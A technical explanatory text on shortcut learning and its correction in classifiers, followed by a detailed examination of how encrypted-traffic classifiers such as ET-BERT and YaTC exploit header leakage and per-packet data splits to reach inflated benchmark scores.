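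The balanced set should consist of examples the network has not seen, because memorised examples hardly change the last layer. The set's size depends on the rarest group. With four groups and eight examples in the rarest, the set has 32 examples.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a related method, Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation (MARLA), which does not need group labels. They set aside a fifth of the training data, train a network on the rest, and record the probability *p* that the network gives to the correct class of each set-aside example. They then give each of these examples a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − *p*)), so examples with a low *p* count for more, and the constant γ controls how much more.

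The next step looks at the network's internal representation of each example, the list of numbers *z* that enters the last layer. MARLA finds the *k* directions in which these representations vary most once the weights are applied. If *V* holds these directions and *f*(*x*) is the network's original output, the corrected output is

*f*(*x*) + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*z*

Training adjusts only the small matrix *A*, starting from zero, so it can change the classifier's response only along the chosen directions, which limits overfitting. In a comparison without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, including 82.8 percent on CelebA, where ordinary training reached 57.6 percent. Allowing the correction to change the whole last layer reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.1 to 82.0 percent.

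MARLA still relies on the assumptions that the network's low-probability examples reveal the failures that matter and that these failures lie along a few directions. Noisy labels can make the first assumption false, just as they can fill JTT's error set with mislabeled examples. When Gourabathina and colleagues revealed only one attribute, such as race or gender, and tested on groups that also involved other attributes, MARLA did best in six of nine settings, but in neither of the two chest X-ray settings.

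### Comparing environments

Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, instead of group labels. It searches for a representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. This is meant to drop features whose relation to the label changes between environments.

Suppose the shortcut from the two-feature example is right 95 percent of the time in one hospital and 70 percent in another. The best classifier for the first hospital gives the shortcut log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94, and the best for the second gives it ln(7/3) = 0.85, so no single classifier that uses the shortcut is best in both. The core feature has log-odds of 1.39 in both hospitals, so a representation that keeps only the core feature meets the condition.

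If the shortcut were equally reliable in both hospitals, as chest tubes may be for identifying collapsed lungs, IRM would not penalize the classifier for using it. Collecting data from more places helps only if the shortcut's reliability varies between them.

Independent comparisons have also raised doubts about the practical benefit of methods designed for new environments. Delzer and Bender cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) among the benchmark studies that tested many methods under the same conditions. Such studies have sometimes found that ordinary training does as well or better. A new method can therefore seem better than it is if its developers tune it more carefully than the ordinary model they compare it with.

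Recent results for IRM are mixed. Gourabathina and colleagues found that, without group labels, IRM had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, with 89.9 percent against 93.3 percent on the heart registry and 64.7 percent against 72.1 percent on intensive-care records. On chest X-rays, where IRM could use group labels for race during training, its worst-group accuracy was 71.4 percent, against 41.7 percent for ordinary training. These are different datasets, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

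### A comparison with few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared methods from separate lines of research in a harder setting. They made nine image classification tasks from five datasets. The shortcuts were background brightness in artificial pictures of squares, watermark opacity on smiling and unsmiling faces, gender in a hair-colour task, the colour cast of tissue images from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. Except in the follicle task, each of the rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images.

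They began with a network that had already learned the shortcut and applied five corrections to it. DFR and Group DRO were two of them. The other three use techniques developed to explain a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes that component from every input.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.
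- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits training images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The table gives averages over the nine tasks, calculated from the published results with correct group labels. CFKD did not use group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Tasks with the highest mean accuracy |
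|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 6 |

CFKD did best overall but failed on one version of the tissue task, where it left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging the edited tissue images requires expert knowledge.

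The ranking also reflects choices that put some methods at a disadvantage. DFR retrained on images that the network had already seen, and in most tasks the network classified all 32 of them correctly before the correction. In the follicle task, where the network initially got only 81.6 percent of the balanced set's 372 images right, DFR raised mean accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 percent, close to CFKD's 83.9 percent. Group DRO also started from a trained network, although developers normally use it from the beginning of training.

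However, Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert who would normally act as CFKD's teacher with a model trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. This gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. Both had also worked on CFKD before. They did not test JTT or IRM, and they used only one network design.

On the squares task with the stronger correlation, DFR more likely failed because it lacked new and varied examples than because it retrained only the last layer. One of their explanations for DFR's weak results is that such retraining may not be enough when the features are simple. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer in their experiments, and it reached a mean accuracy of 94.5 percent on this task, compared with 52.1 percent for DFR.

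Delzer and Bender also replaced the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. In four of the nine tasks, they could not obtain usable labels. Even with correct labels, accuracy in a group of two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. In one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied at layer 1, but layer 6 gave the best results on the test set.

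### Why outside information is necessary

The two-feature example shows why these methods can't work from the training data alone. Suppose instead that the core feature were right 95 percent of the time and the shortcut 80 percent. The training data would look exactly the same. JTT would again copy the cases where the 95 percent feature is wrong, and the final classifier would follow the shortcut. Developers can tell the two situations apart only if they know something about the intended deployment or have data in which the shortcut fails.

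A validation set can supply information about the shortcut even without group labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class of bird appears about equally often on land and water backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on the background is right only about half the time in each class. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy therefore favours models that ignore the background. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, a classifier that relies on the background would score about 95 percent in both classes. The Waterbirds scores of methods tuned "without group labels", including MARLA's 90.1 percent, may therefore overstate how well these methods would work when every available example comes from the same biased collection.

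## What a classifier can see in encrypted traffic

A classifier for encrypted network traffic takes data passing between computers and identifies the application or website that produced it. Network operators use traffic classification to manage their networks and maintain service quality, and security teams use it to detect malware and intrusions. *SoK*, a review of the field by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), also lists lawful interception among its uses. Researchers often have to train and test these classifiers on a single collection of recordings.

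An older technique, deep packet inspection, searches the content of traffic for known words and patterns. Encryption hides that content, so researchers have turned to machine learning.

### Packets, headers and flows

Computers send data over the internet in packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds the application's data, and several headers, which hold the information needed to deliver it. The Ethernet header contains hardware (MAC) addresses for the local network, and the IP header contains the internet addresses of the sending and receiving computers. The next header belongs to a transport protocol, usually either TCP, which puts the data in order and resends anything lost, or the simpler UDP.

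A flow is all the packets, in both directions, that share the same two IP addresses, two ports and transport protocol. Loading one web page usually creates several flows, because the browser fetches images and scripts from different servers. Some papers call a two-way flow a session and use "flow" for one direction only.

| Header field | Purpose | Behaviour within one flow |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Identify the two computers | Constant |
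| Ports | Identify the program or service at each end | Constant |
| IP identification number | Helps reassemble packets split in transit | Often rises from packet to packet |
| Time to live (TTL) | Limits how many routers a packet can pass through | Usually constant in each direction |
| TCP sequence number | Gives the position of the packet's first byte in the data sent | Starts at a random value and rises with the data sent |
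| TCP acknowledgement number | Gives the next byte expected from the other side | Follows the other side's sequence number |
| TCP timestamps | Measure delay using both computers' clocks | Rise slowly |
| TCP window size | Limits how much data the other side may send | Varies with memory and network conditions |

A sequence number can take about 4.3 billion values. Sending one megabyte raises it by a million, or 0.02 percent of that range, so sequence numbers are close together within a flow and usually far apart between flows. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, therefore call sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps implicit flow identifiers, as distinct from addresses and ports, which are explicit. A sequence number contains no information about the application, but a classifier can use it to match a packet to others from the same flow that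 were labelled in the training data.

### What encryption leaves visible

Most websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, whose current version is 1.3. The browser first sends a Client Hello message, which lists the encryption methods it supports and usually includes the server's name in plain text, in a field called the server name indication (SNI). Once the browser and server have agreed on keys, TLS encrypts all the application's data. Version 1.3 also encrypts parts of the opening exchange, or handshake, that earlier versions left readable. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server name as well. Where the name is readable, a network operator can identify the website without a classifier.

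TLS does not encrypt the IP and TCP headers. It also leaves the size, direction and timing of packets visible, although the communicating computers can add padding to disguise the size. A virtual private network (VPN) hides more by placing each packet inside an encrypted one addressed to the VPN's server, but an observer can still measure the size, direction and timing of the outer packets.

Packet sizes alone can reveal which website a flow comes from, because websites send different amounts of text, images and video in different orders. *ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers on traffic from 120 websites. One of them, FS-Net, is a network that uses only the sequence of packet sizes. It identified the right website for 86.4 percent of flows, while random guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time. Packet sizes depend on what a website sends, so they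 are plausible core features, though a redesign may change them.

### Three shared datasets

Many papers test their classifiers on the same public datasets. One of these, ISCX-VPN, published in 2016 by researchers at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains traffic from web browsing, email, chat, streaming, file transfer and internet calls. The researchers recorded traffic from applications such as Skype and Hangouts in controlled conditions, with and without a VPN. Later papers use the recordings to identify the service or application, or to detect the VPN.

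USTC-TFC has 20 classes: ten ordinary applications, such as Gmail and BitTorrent, and ten kinds of malware that researchers ran in controlled environments. In both datasets, each recording has one label, which applies to every packet and flow in it.

A recording labeled with an application's name also contains traffic that the application did not produce, such as messages computers send to find each other on the local network. Zhao and colleagues found that such packets made up about 5 percent of ISCX-VPN and 10 percent of USTC-TFC. If these packets differ between recordings, a classifier can use them to identify the recording instead of the application.

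Lin and colleagues collected the third dataset, CSTNET-TLS1.3, from the China Science and Technology Network between March and July 2021. It contains 46,372 flows from 120 websites. They recorded existing traffic instead of generating their own, and labelled each flow separately by its server name. The public version omits the TCP handshake and the Client Hello, so a classifier cannot read the label from the server name.

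### Five pre-trained classifiers

Labelled traffic is scarce, but operators can record large amounts of unlabelled traffic. Several research groups therefore start by pre-training a neural network on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in hidden bytes. This trains an encoder, the part of the network that turns its input into a list of numbers. The researchers then add a small classifier and train the whole network on labelled traffic, which is called fine-tuning.

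The table describes five such models. The entries for TrafficFormer and netFound, and for NetMamba's addresses and ports, follow Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Input | Pre-training task | Identifying fields removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Bytes of one packet, or of five consecutive packets in a flow | Predict hidden two-byte units, and decide whether two segments belong together | Ethernet and IP headers and TCP ports removed |
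| YaTC | 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes from each of five packets, arranged as an image | Reconstruct the image with 90 percent of it hidden | Ethernet header removed, ports set to zero, IP addresses randomised |
| NetMamba | Fixed numbers of header and payload bytes from the first packets of a flow | Reconstruct hidden pieces of the byte sequence | Ethernet header removed, IP addresses and ports set to zero |
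| TrafficFormer | Packet bytes, treated like text | Predict hidden units, and identify the direction, order and flow of packets | IP addresses and ports randomised, some other fields varied during training |
| netFound | Header fields, the first 12 payload bytes, and the direction and timing of packets | Predict hidden units | IP addresses, ports and server names omitted |

ET-BERT, YaTC and TrafficFormer are transformers, networks that compare the parts of an input with one another, and netFound has a similar design. In a standard transformer, computation grows with the square of the input's length. NetMamba instead processes the input from beginning to end while updating an internal state, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report in *NetMamba* that the model classifies traffic up to 60 times as fast as earlier models.

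All five models remove or alter addresses and ports, but other identifying information can remain. ET-BERT, for example, removes the whole IP header but only the ports from the TCP header, which leaves the sequence and acknowledgement numbers.

The published scores are high. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, in percent, that Lin and colleagues reported for ET-BERT. ISCX-Tor is a related dataset of traffic sent through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

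| Dataset and task | Classes | Flows | Given one packet | Given five packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN, services | 12 | 3,694 | 98.9 | 97.3 |
| ISCX-VPN, applications | 17 | 2,329 | 99.4 | 73.1 |
| ISCX-Tor, applications | 16 | 3,021 | 99.2 | 58.9 |
| USTC-TFC, applications | 20 | 9,853 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3, websites | 120 | 46,372 | 97.4 | 94.3 |

ET-BERT did much better with one packet than with five on two of the tasks, which is odd because five packets contain more information. One possible reason is that the researchers had far fewer flows than packets for training. Another is leakage between packets of the same flow. Zhao and colleagues found that single-packet scores fell sharply when they kept each flow on one side of the train-test split.

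*Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that YaTC was 98.1 percent accurate on ISCX-VPN and 97.9 percent accurate on USTC-TFC. NetMamba's accuracy was above 90 percent on every task and above 99 percent on some. Its successor, *NetMamba+* (2026), adds a method for handling classes of unequal size and again reports better results than earlier models.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers prepare the same recordings differently and may use different numbers of classes. In the YaTC paper, for example, ET-BERT's accuracy on ISCX-VPN was only 87.7 percent.

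Two experiments seemed to show that pre-training helps. When Lin and colleagues allowed at most 100 training packets per class on the ISCX-VPN applications, ET-BERT's macro-F1 was 94.0 percent with pre-training and 56.4 percent without it. YaTC's developers tested both models on a dataset of mobile applications that they had not used for pre-training. Pre-training raised YaTC's F1 score from 69.9 to 82.4 percent, but raised ET-BERT's by only 0.3 points.

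### Predicting hidden ciphertext

Predicting hidden words is a useful task for text because the visible words limit what the hidden ones can be. In well-encrypted data, or ciphertext, the visible bytes don't help predict the hidden ones, because without the key they all look like independent random numbers. TLS 1.3 also turns the same message into different ciphertext each time.

Suppose a hidden unit can take *K* equally likely values, and the model gives the *k*-th value a probability *q*ₖ. Its expected loss is

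−(1/*K*) Σ ln *q*ₖ ≥ ln *K*

ET-BERT's loss on random ciphertext is lowest when it gives every value the same probability. Its two-byte units have 65,536 possible values, so this loss can't fall below ln 65,536 = 11.09. YaTC minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, so its best prediction for a random byte is always the average value, 127.5, which is typically off by about 74 on a scale from 0 to 255.

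The calculation for ET-BERT assumes that neighbouring units do not share bytes. If they do, the model can fill in a missing unit by copying the shared bytes from its neighbours, without learning anything about the application.

Pre-training a model to predict hidden bytes can teach it about headers, handshakes and padding. But payloads take up three quarters of the space YaTC gives each packet, so much of the task may be impossible when the traffic is encrypted. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it makes little or no sense for encrypted payloads. netFound largely avoids the problem by using only the first 12 payload bytes, some of which TLS leaves unencrypted.

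Random ciphertext can't help with classification either, because its bytes are equally likely under every label and so add nothing to the log-odds.

Lin and colleagues argue that real ciphers are not perfectly random and that ET-BERT can use the remaining patterns. They applied 15 statistical tests to the output of five ciphers and treated a p-value of 1 as perfect randomness. None of the 75 results reached 1, so they concluded that the ciphers had failed. This misreads the tests, because truly random sequences produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, 3.75 of 75 results should fall below 0.05, and four did, so these tests provide no good evidence of a usable pattern. YaTC's developers say that a thorough understanding of encrypted payloads is impossible.

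Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training ET-BERT and YaTC to distinguish ten websites from encrypted payloads alone, on two datasets of TLS 1.3 traffic. ET-BERT's average accuracy was 12 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and YaTC's was 30 percent. Replacing the encrypted bytes with random ones changed neither average, so the models had not used any pattern in the ciphertext.

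Giving every encrypted byte the same value instead raised YaTC's accuracy to 39 percent. The payload's length was then the only clue left, and YaTC could use it more easily without the random bytes. Cutting the space for payload data by a quarter lowered accuracy to 35 percent, and cutting it by half lowered accuracy to 31 percent. These results cover two models and modern ciphers, so they do not rule out patterns in older, weaker encryption.

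### How much of the traffic was encrypted

A classifier can score well on a dataset of "encrypted" traffic without finding patterns in ciphertext if much of the traffic is readable. Wickramasinghe and colleagues looked for TLS and the related protocols DTLS and QUIC in each flow of five datasets. The table gives the percentage of flows in which they found none of the three.

| Dataset | Flows counted as unencrypted |
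|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN | 98.9 |
| USTC-TFC | 94.7 |
| ISCX-Tor | 89.3 |
| Cross-Platform (mobile applications) | 69.7 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 0 |

These figures count flows, not bytes, so thousands of tiny flows may outweigh a few large encrypted ones. The method could also count encrypted traffic as unencrypted if an application or VPN used another encryption protocol. Even so, Lin and colleagues had themselves noticed readable application data in USTC-TFC's malware traffic and thought it made classification easier.

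The older datasets also contain traffic encrypted with the now-obsolete ciphers RC4 and 3DES. Lin and colleagues attributed ET-BERT's near-perfect scores on these datasets partly to weak ciphers, but readable payloads are a simpler explanation. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not retrain the models on only the encrypted part of the old datasets, which would have tested this explanation.

### What the models used instead

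The same review examined more than two dozen classifiers that use raw packet bytes. None of the studies hid fields such as TCP sequence numbers. Many used the first 784 bytes of a flow, which usually include the server name. Where researchers had also used that name to label the flow, the input contained the information that determined the label.

To measure the effect of header fields, Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained ET-BERT and YaTC on traffic from ten websites in each of two datasets. They tried 12 ways of selecting packets and bytes. With all headers intact, average accuracy was 96 percent for ET-BERT and 90 percent for YaTC. When they randomised the MAC addresses, IP addresses and ports, it fell to 51 percent for ET-BERT and 62 percent for YaTC. They had randomised the same fields in the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the drop.

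Randomising the server name as well had little effect. In the selections that began at the start of a flow, it lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 17 to 16 percent and YaTC's from 44 to 38 percent. The name's position depends on the browser, so the bytes the models received did not always include the name.

The original preprocessing for ET-BERT and YaTC removed some identifying fields, and average accuracy was then 91 percent for ET-BERT and 93 percent for YaTC. Randomising the remaining suspect fields, including sequence numbers, timestamps and window sizes, reduced accuracy to 59 and 68 percent respectively, so much of the original accuracy depended on those fields.

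Some of these fields are less reliable than others. A sequence number starts at a random value in every flow, so it can't identify a website in new traffic. A server's address may identify a website as long as the site keeps that address and no other site shares it.

### CipherSpectrum

Wickramasinghe and colleagues built a replacement dataset, CipherSpectrum, from fully encrypted traffic. Between January and March 2024, automated copies of Firefox and Chromium repeatedly visited 660 pages on 132 websites from a university network, using each of the three main TLS 1.3 encryption methods in turn. The finished dataset has 40 classes, with 1,000 flows per class for each method, for a total of 120,000. As in CSTNET-TLS1.3, the labels come from the server name.

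Addresses and ports mattered more in CipherSpectrum than in CSTNET-TLS1.3. Averaged over the 12 ways of selecting data, randomising them lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 96 to about 33 percent on CipherSpectrum, but only from 96 to 70 percent on CSTNET-TLS1.3. One possible reason is that the researchers visited every CipherSpectrum site under similar conditions, which left fewer other differences between the classes. Another is that CipherSpectrum includes the opening handshake, which looks similar for many websites and takes up much of the input when a model receives only the start of a flow.

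CipherSpectrum removes the problem of readable payloads, but its traffic comes from scripted visits on one network over eight weeks. A high score on it would not show that a classifier works for human users, on other networks, or after the websites change.

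## Splitting by packet and splitting by flow

A per-packet split randomly assigns each packet to the training or test set, so nearly every test packet has labelled packets from the same flow in the training data. A classifier can use TCP sequence numbers to match the test packet to them. A per-flow split avoids this problem by keeping all packets of a flow in the same set.

### How the label leaks

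The calculation is the same as for patients with several X-rays. If researchers randomly assign 80 percent of the packets to training, and a test packet comes from a flow of *n* packets, the probability that the training set contains at least one other packet of that flow is

1 − 0.2^(*n* − 1)

If 80 percent of packets are randomly assigned to the training set and the rest to the test set, the chance that a test packet has at least one other packet from its flow in the training set is 80 percent for a flow of two packets, 96 percent for three and 99.8 percent for five. A flow can have thousands of packets.

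To use the leak, the classifier has to recognise which training packets came from the same flow. Sequence numbers have 2³² possible values. If two packets travel in the same direction and less than 1 MiB (2²⁰ bytes) of data separates them, their sequence numbers differ by less than 2²⁰. A number from an unrelated flow falls within that distance, on either side, with probability

2 × 2²⁰ / 2³² = 1/2,048

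The acknowledgement number follows the other computer's sequence number, which starts at its own random value. An unrelated flow therefore matches on both numbers with probability 1/2,048², or about one in 4 million.

The CSTNET-TLS1.3 dataset has 46,372 flows. If each flow covers only a narrow range of sequence and acknowledgment numbers, a packet's sequence number will be close to those of about 23 unrelated flows. Only about one packet in 90 will match an unrelated flow on both numbers, so the pair almost always identifies the flow. Zhao and colleagues describe the pair as an implicit identifier of about 64 bits. TCP timestamps also help identify the flow.

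Every packet has the same label as its flow, so a classifier that matches a test packet to its flow can copy the label from the flow's training packets. ET-BERT reads bytes in two-byte units, and the first two bytes of a sequence number change only once every 65,536 bytes of data. The network can therefore memorise which values in that position go with which website, without comparing sequence numbers.

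In deployment, nobody has labelled any packets of a new flow. An operator who had a label for one packet could copy that label to the rest of the flow without a classifier.

Other fields can also link packets to a label. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) identified flows by their two ports and transport protocol, ignoring addresses and sequence numbers. On average, 87 percent of these combinations occurred in only one application, and those combinations covered 78 percent of the packets. The link was weaker for Netflix and Spotify, where a few large flows carried most of the packets and shared their combinations with flows from other applications.

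The leak can also distort comparisons between models. In 2022, Lin and colleagues reported that ET-BERT improved on existing work by 10.0 percent on the CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites. One of the models they compared it with, FS-Net, uses only packet sizes, so it could not have copied labels by matching sequence numbers.

### Two splits and two ways of training

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the split on ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba, TrafficFormer, netFound and their own model, Pcap-Encoder. They trained each model with a per-packet split and a per-flow split, using both a frozen and a trainable encoder for each split. When the encoder is frozen, only a small classifier on top of it learns from the labelled traffic, so the score depends heavily on what the encoder learned in pre-training.

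The table gives their accuracies, in percent, for identifying which of the 120 CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites a single packet came from.

| Model | Trainable, per-packet split | Trainable, per-flow split | Frozen, per-packet split | Frozen, per-flow split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 29.7 |
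| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 71.0 |

ET-BERT's accuracy was 69.4 points lower under the per-flow split when its encoder was trainable, but only 6.6 points lower when the encoder was frozen. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a network has to change its weights to store which sequence numbers belong to which website. A frozen encoder can't do this, and its summary of a packet may not preserve the sequence number precisely enough for the small classifier to use.

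The split had a smaller effect on the 16 applications in ISCX-VPN, possibly because much of this dataset is unencrypted and readable content can help classify new flows too. ET-BERT's accuracy with a trainable encoder fell from 96.8 to 82.8 percent, and YaTC's fell from 98.5 to 79.1 percent. But macro-F1 fell more than accuracy, from 97.0 to 69.7 percent for ET-BERT, so the models did worse on the rarer applications.

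The leak found in these experiments does not explain every high score in the literature. Zhao and colleagues list per-packet splits for the original ET-BERT and TrafficFormer studies, but per-flow splits for NetMamba and netFound. They could not determine which split YaTC's developers used. The high scores published for NetMamba and netFound must therefore have other explanations, such as similarities between flows from the same recording.

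NetMamba and netFound were also at a disadvantage on single packets because they were designed for whole flows. To fit their input format, Zhao and colleagues repeated each packet, five times for most of the flow models and 72 times for netFound. No real flow looks like this, so some of the low accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input.

### Hiding the implicit identifiers

If the models matched packets by their implicit identifiers, hiding those fields should lower the per-packet score. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ET-BERT with a trainable encoder, again using the 120 websites.

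| Split | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | None | 97.4 |
| Per-packet | Identifiers randomised in the test data only | 19.5 |
| Per-packet | Identifiers hidden in both training and test data | 52.2 |
| Per-packet | Training started from random weights | 97.1 |
| Per-flow | None | 28.0 |

Hiding the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in both the training and test data lowered ET-BERT's accuracy by 45.2 points. This is strong evidence that ET-BERT had used these identifiers, since the model was retrained on inputs without them and the data was still split by packet.

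Randomising the identifiers only in the test data had a larger effect, but that effect overstates how much ET-BERT relied on them. A randomised sequence number removes a clue and can also mislead the network, because the new value may resemble one it has memorised for another website. This may be why accuracy fell to 19.5 percent, below even the per-flow score.

With the identifiers hidden in both sets, ET-BERT was still 24.2 points more accurate with the per-packet split than with the per-flow split. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some leakage remained. For example, ET-BERT received the TCP window size, which may be similar in neighbouring packets of the same flow. The two splits also used different training data, which could explain part of the difference.

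Simpler models can also exploit the leak. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 92.6 percent accurate with the per-packet split even without IP addresses. Sequence and acknowledgement numbers were among the fields it used most.

### What the random starting weights show

When ET-BERT was trained from random weights instead of its pre-trained ones, its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the pre-training is mostly useless, but the experiment does not show whether it helps with a per-flow split or with few labelled packets. With so many labelled packets and such a large leak, the model could score above 97 percent without pre-training, which left little room for pre-training to improve the result.

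The benefit Lin and colleagues found with few labelled packets from ISCX-VPN is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues point out that ET-BERT's pre-training data included ISCX-VPN, so the encoder may have been trained on traffic from the recordings used in the test. Repeating the comparison with a per-flow split and pre-training data that excludes ISCX-VPN would show whether the benefit is real.

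Zhao and colleagues also examined the encoder's output directly. For each packet, they found the five packets with the most similar output (its nearest neighbours) and counted how many came from the same website. This measure is called 5-NN purity.

With ET-BERT's frozen encoder, 71 percent of packets had no neighbour from the same website among their five neighbours, and only 4 percent had all five from the same website. After training on the labelled packets, 97 percent had all five. If the neighbours were random and all 120 websites supplied the same number of packets, (119/120)⁵, or 96 percent, of packets would have no neighbour from the same website. The frozen encoder therefore seems to group related packets to some extent, although unequal class sizes would also lower the 96 percent figure.

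The high purity after training may arise because a packet's nearest neighbours come from its own flow, and packets of the same flow always have the same label. The purity therefore does not show that ET-BERT had learned what distinguishes the websites. Counting only neighbours from other flows would distinguish between these two explanations.

### An encoder trained on packet headers

Zhao and colleagues designed Pcap-Encoder to learn from packet headers instead of encrypted payloads. They started with T5, a language network that takes a text as input and produces another text as output. They wrote each packet as a series of hexadecimal words, with two bytes per word, and trained the network in two stages:

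1. The encoder compresses a packet into a single list of numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the packet from it. The compression simply averages the lists that the encoder produces for the individual pieces of text.
2. The network receives a packet together with a question about its headers, such as "What is the time to live of the packet?" Some questions require a calculation, such as whether the IP checksum is correct.

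The training traffic, about 500,000 packets, came from two public collections and a university campus. Zhao and colleagues wrote eight types of question and generated 50,000 examples from them. They asked about the payload's length but nothing else about it, since they assumed that encryption would make such questions unanswerable. The network answered 98.2 percent of the test questions correctly.

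With a frozen encoder and a per-flow split, Pcap-Encoder identified the website for 71.0 percent of packets. Without the reconstruction stage it scored 63.6 percent, and the original T5 encoder, with neither pre-training stage, scored 8.5 percent. Pre-training therefore made a large difference, unlike with ET-BERT. Making the encoder trainable raised accuracy only to 77.3 percent.

However, Pcap-Encoder's input included IP addresses, which the other models' developers had removed or altered. When Zhao and colleagues removed the addresses, Pcap-Encoder's macro-F1 fell from 63.7 to 13.0 percent, below the 24.0 percent for TrafficFormer's frozen encoder. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Pcap-Encoder learned more from the remaining headers than the other models did.

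Simple models did even better when they received the same header information, including addresses, as a table of separate fields. LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones, had a macro-F1 of 82.4 percent, and the random forest had 78.0 percent. The random forest took 22 seconds to train and validate on the ISCX-VPN applications. The pre-trained models took 2 to 500 times as long, and Pcap-Encoder was the second slowest of them.

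### Other differences between the two splits

A fair comparison of the two splits should change only whether packets from the same flow can appear in both the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues also changed how they built the training set.

For the per-flow split, they divided the data about seven to one between training and testing. They then balanced the training set by discarding packets until every website had as many as the website with the fewest. This left 822 packets for each of the 120 websites, or 98,640 in total. They used a third of these for validation in each run, so the model trained on about 548 packets per website. The test set kept its original proportions and had 553,994 packets. If the seven-to-one ratio applied to packets, balancing discarded about 97 percent of the training data.

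For the per-packet split, Zhao and colleagues followed ET-BERT's original procedure and randomly assigned 80 percent of packets to training, 10 percent to validation and 10 percent to testing. They do not give the size of this training set or say that they balanced it. ET-BERT's procedure allowed up to 5,000 packets per class, so up to 4,000 could go to training. If they used the same limit, some websites had about seven times as many training packets as in the per-flow experiment.

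A model trained on an unbalanced set can also learn which websites are more common, which helps if the test set has the same proportions. A training set with equal numbers from every website doesn't provide this information. The fall from 97.4 to 28.0 percent therefore combines the effects of the leak, a smaller training set and different class proportions.

The leak probably still accounts for much of the fall. Hiding the identifiers lowered ET-BERT's score by 45.2 points without any change to the split. Pcap-Encoder's accuracy with a trainable encoder fell by only 11.3 points between the splits, so the smaller, balanced training set did not by itself cause every model to fail. The Pcap-Encoder result is weaker evidence, because that model could use IP addresses that remained informative in new flows.

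A direct test would keep the number of training packets per website and the class proportions in the test set the same under both splits. The remaining difference in accuracy would be a much better estimate of how much the leak contributes.

### Changing the number of packets per flow

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the opportunity for leakage by changing how many packets they kept from each flow. With only one packet per flow, no test packet can come from the same flow as a training packet, so splitting by packet is equivalent to splitting by flow. This overlap becomes possible with two packets per flow and more likely as the number increases.

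With one packet per flow, accuracy was nearly the same under both splits. The gap grew as the researchers kept more packets per flow, reaching 17.83 points on ISCX-VPN and 4.26 points on USTC-TFC when they used all of them. Keeping more packets also enlarges the training set, but it does so under both splits, so a larger training set alone would not obviously widen the gap.

The gap is much smaller than the one for ET-BERT on the 120 websites. The datasets differ, and the classifier had access to every header field, including addresses that may stay the same from one flow to another. The type of model may matter too. For their experiments on header fields, Yu and colleagues used a linear classifier that treats each field value as a separate word. Such a model can match packets with identical acknowledgement numbers, but it can't use the fact that two different sequence numbers are close together.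 A neural network that processes individual bytes may be able to exploit more of the leak.

Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on one field at a time. On ISCX-VPN, a classifier trained only on the acknowledgement number had a macro-F1 28.4 points higher with a per-packet split than with a per-flow split. For the sequence number, the difference was 21.6 points. On USTC-TFC, the differences were 10.4 and 9.5 points, respectively.

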